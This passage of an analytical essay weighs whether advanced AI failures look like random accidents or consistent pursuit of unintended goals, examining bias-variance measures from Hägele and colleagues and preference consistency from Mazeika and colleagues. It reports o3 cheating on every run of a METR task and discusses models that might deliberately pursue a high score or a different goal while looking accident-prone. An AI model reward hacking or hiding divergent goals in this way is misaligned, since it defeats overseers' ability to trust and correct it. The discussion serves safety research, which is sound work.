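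Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would favour failed integration over values as an explanation only if variance corresponded to failed integration and bias to values, and the correspondence isn't close.

Someone who forgets the forecast every morning makes the same mistake each time, so their error is all bias, even though nothing is wrong with their values. AI systems can also fail consistently without having unusual goals. In the same 141 situations, fourteen of Li and colleagues' fast systems all got every fact right but chose wrongly. If the answer key was correct, something in those situations seems to have misled many kinds of systems in the same way.

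Different values can also produce variance. If conflicting training has left a model honest in some attempts and intent on a high score in others, small random differences may determine which it is each time. Its failures would then look like accidents even though some of them were deliberate.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that training rewards by mistake. They don't believe their own tasks involved such rewards to any meaningful extent. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve and other kinds of error shrink. o3 may be an example. It cheated in every run of one of METR's tasks, and if success means passing the tests honestly, that failure was entirely bias.

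### A large share of a small error

Critics have objected that a system can have high error-incoherence and still be extremely good at getting what it aims for. If its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance is 0.001, variance makes up 99.9% of its error, but the error is tiny. A less capable system with a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 has a lower share of variance, 50%, but is far less reliable. A high share is therefore not evidence that a system is too disorganised to carry out a plan.

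The defence of the measure is that it is meant to describe only failures. Bias here means distance from what the developers intended. If it is close to zero, the system does what they wanted on average, and its errors don't all lead to the same unwanted outcome. That is better than an equally large error consisting entirely of bias.

This is a fair answer for the tasks that researchers have measured, but it is less reassuring about rare tasks, because variance's share of the error is calculated over many tasks together. Suppose a system faces 100,000 tasks and fails at random in 1% of its attempts at each. If every failure counts as 1, the total error is 1,000, with 10 from bias and 990 from variance. If we add one task that the system always fails because it is pursuing a different goal, variance's share falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%. If that task is guarding against the theft of a dangerous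 program, the most important failure has almost no effect on the measure.

The critics also point out that harder tasks lead to more mistakes of many kinds, but there is no reason to expect a wrong goal to become more common just because a task is hard. A rising share of variance would then be weak evidence about goals.

### Whether models' preferences become more consistent

A more direct approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of utilities could account for the choices. More capable models had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single scale fitted their choices better. This is roughly what one would expect from the money-pump argument, although nobody was exploiting these models.

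A model can have stable preferences on average and still answer unpredictably. If it consistently picks A over B 55% of the time, we can place A slightly above B on a fixed scale, but someone who asks only once still has a 45% chance of getting B. Stable preferences therefore do not necessarily conflict with what Hägele and colleagues saw when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, with two possible answers. The model switched between the answers in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example because its answers were among the most variable in the set.

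Consistent preferences aren't necessarily the ones developers intended. Mazeika and colleagues reported that some models valued human lives differently depending on the person's country, which their developers presumably didn't intend. These results come from answers to hypothetical questions, so they show only which preferences a model states. A model could state the same preferences every time and still act on others when carrying out a task.
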